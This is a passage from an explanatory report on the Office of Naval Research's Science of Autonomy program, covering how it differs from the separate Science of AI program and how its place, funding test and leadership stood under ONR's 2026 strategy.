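### Autonomy research and AI research

In 2018, ONR brought AI research from four departments together in one funding call, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence for the Naval Domain*. It offered basic research awards averaging up to $500,000 a year for four years. ONR counted three of Science of Autonomy's four areas as part of this effort: learning, human interaction and perception. It left out the fourth, self-organizing groups of vehicles.

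The subject came back in one of the call's three topics, which Steinberg led with Behzad Kamgar-Parsi of Code 31. They wanted teams of agents to build a shared picture of their surroundings and plan together without central control, even when some teammates were lost or out of contact. They also asked how much decentralization suits a given task. The topic was close to the area ONR had left out, although the agents' data could include blogs and tweets as well as video from vehicles.

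In 2019 Stack distinguished Science of Autonomy more clearly from ONR's separate Science of AI program. He wrote that Science of Autonomy deals with physical systems that must cope with uncertainty, surprise and change in the naval environment. AI and control theory are two ways to achieve this. Science of AI deals with reasoning, learning and decision-making across many naval problems, whether or not they involve a vehicle.

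Stack's definitions support this division. He defined autonomy as adapting to the world and learning as improving with experience, and noted that neither depends on the other. For example, a submersible with a fixed feedback rule can adapt to a current without learning, and a program can learn to sort intelligence reports without controlling anything physical.

The Office of Naval Research's fiscal 2023 call for Science of AI, *Science of Artificial Intelligence*, mostly fits this account. It draws on five technology areas, none of them Science of Autonomy, and Steinberg is not among the officials responsible for its topics. One topic that doesn't require a vehicle is planning aids for military staff, which researchers could develop with data from games such as *StarCraft*. Another is software agents that help teams manage information, with the relief effort after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013 as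 an example.

The remaining topic is harder to assign to one program. It combines vision and language so that agents can learn about the physical world, and ONR noted that vision supplies details needed for physical interaction. A robot that follows spoken instructions could fit either program. Steinberg was on both teams, which gave ONR a way to coordinate the two programs, but the published calls don't show how he and his colleagues assign such work.

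The programs are easier to tell apart by the physical consequences of a decision than by headings such as "learning" and "human teaming", which both use. Stack even listed distributed AI and communication between machines under Science of AI. Software that identifies ships in stored photographs belongs with AI research, while software that decides how close a boat should go to identify a ship belongs with autonomy, because the approach uses fuel and may break the radio link. The programs differ in emphasis, and some proposals could fit either one. A tool that helps a human staff direct fifty unmanned boats, for example, involves both kinds of problem.

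AI is also not the only source of overlap. The naval cybernetics program, in Code 342, covers human-machine teaming and decentralized collaboration too.

### The program in 2026

ONR joined AI and autonomy again in its new strategy, which DefenseScoop (2026) reported on in July. "AI and Autonomy" is one of the strategy's 11 focus areas, and its research areas include machine learning, the control of autonomous systems, and testing and verification (Office of Naval Research, 2026). The strategy puts human-machine teaming under human and biological systems. It does not name Science of Autonomy, but it is organized by subject, so the omission does not suggest that the program has ended.

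The list had already changed by September. At an industry event that month, the Office of Naval Research (2026) presented AI and autonomy without separate entries for machine learning or for testing and verification, and it had added "Agile, Assured AI and Autonomy". The word "assured" suggests that verification is still a priority under another name.

The strategy's test for funding matters more to the program. ONR wants to concentrate on "Only ONR" problems, which could transform naval capabilities and are unlikely to be solved in time by anyone else. It plans to drop projects that do not fit. It interprets the test broadly for basic research, because such work seldom offers returns that attract companies, and more narrowly for applied research. Science of Autonomy includes both, so its early applied work may be harder to defend than its basic research.

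In April, Rachel Riley, the chief of naval research, had similarly told a panel on autonomy, "We start with basic research," as Duffie reported. She was also moving ONR toward subjects that companies ignore but that will matter in 15 years, according to Defense One's *Navy scientists seek tech breakthroughs in areas that companies ignore* (2026). A plausible example is vehicles that must work for months with poor communications.

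The program page cites the Office of Naval Research's *FY25 Long Range Broad Agency Announcement* (2024), N0001425SB001, which has not yet been replaced. It was still open on 25 November 2026, after eight amendments, and was due to close on 31 December. Unlike the fiscal 2017 and 2018 announcements, it does not describe each department's research topics, as the copy in Grantable's *FY25 Long Range Broad Agency Announcement* shows. ONR refers applicants to its website instead. The program page has therefore become the main public statement of Science of Autonomy's priorities, so its outdated instructions matter more.

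There was no visible change in the program's place or leadership during 2026. In January the Office of Naval Research's *Division 351* listed Science of Autonomy and artificial intelligence as separate research areas, under acting division director David Gonzalez. Steinberg was still the program's contact in April. In November ONR's *Sitemap* included Division 351 without any program pages beneath it, but several other divisions had none either, so this is not a sign of closure. However, ONR plans to align its staff with the new focus areas, and the sitemap already groups Code 33's programs that way. A similar change in Code 35 could move Science of Autonomy elsewhere within ONR.
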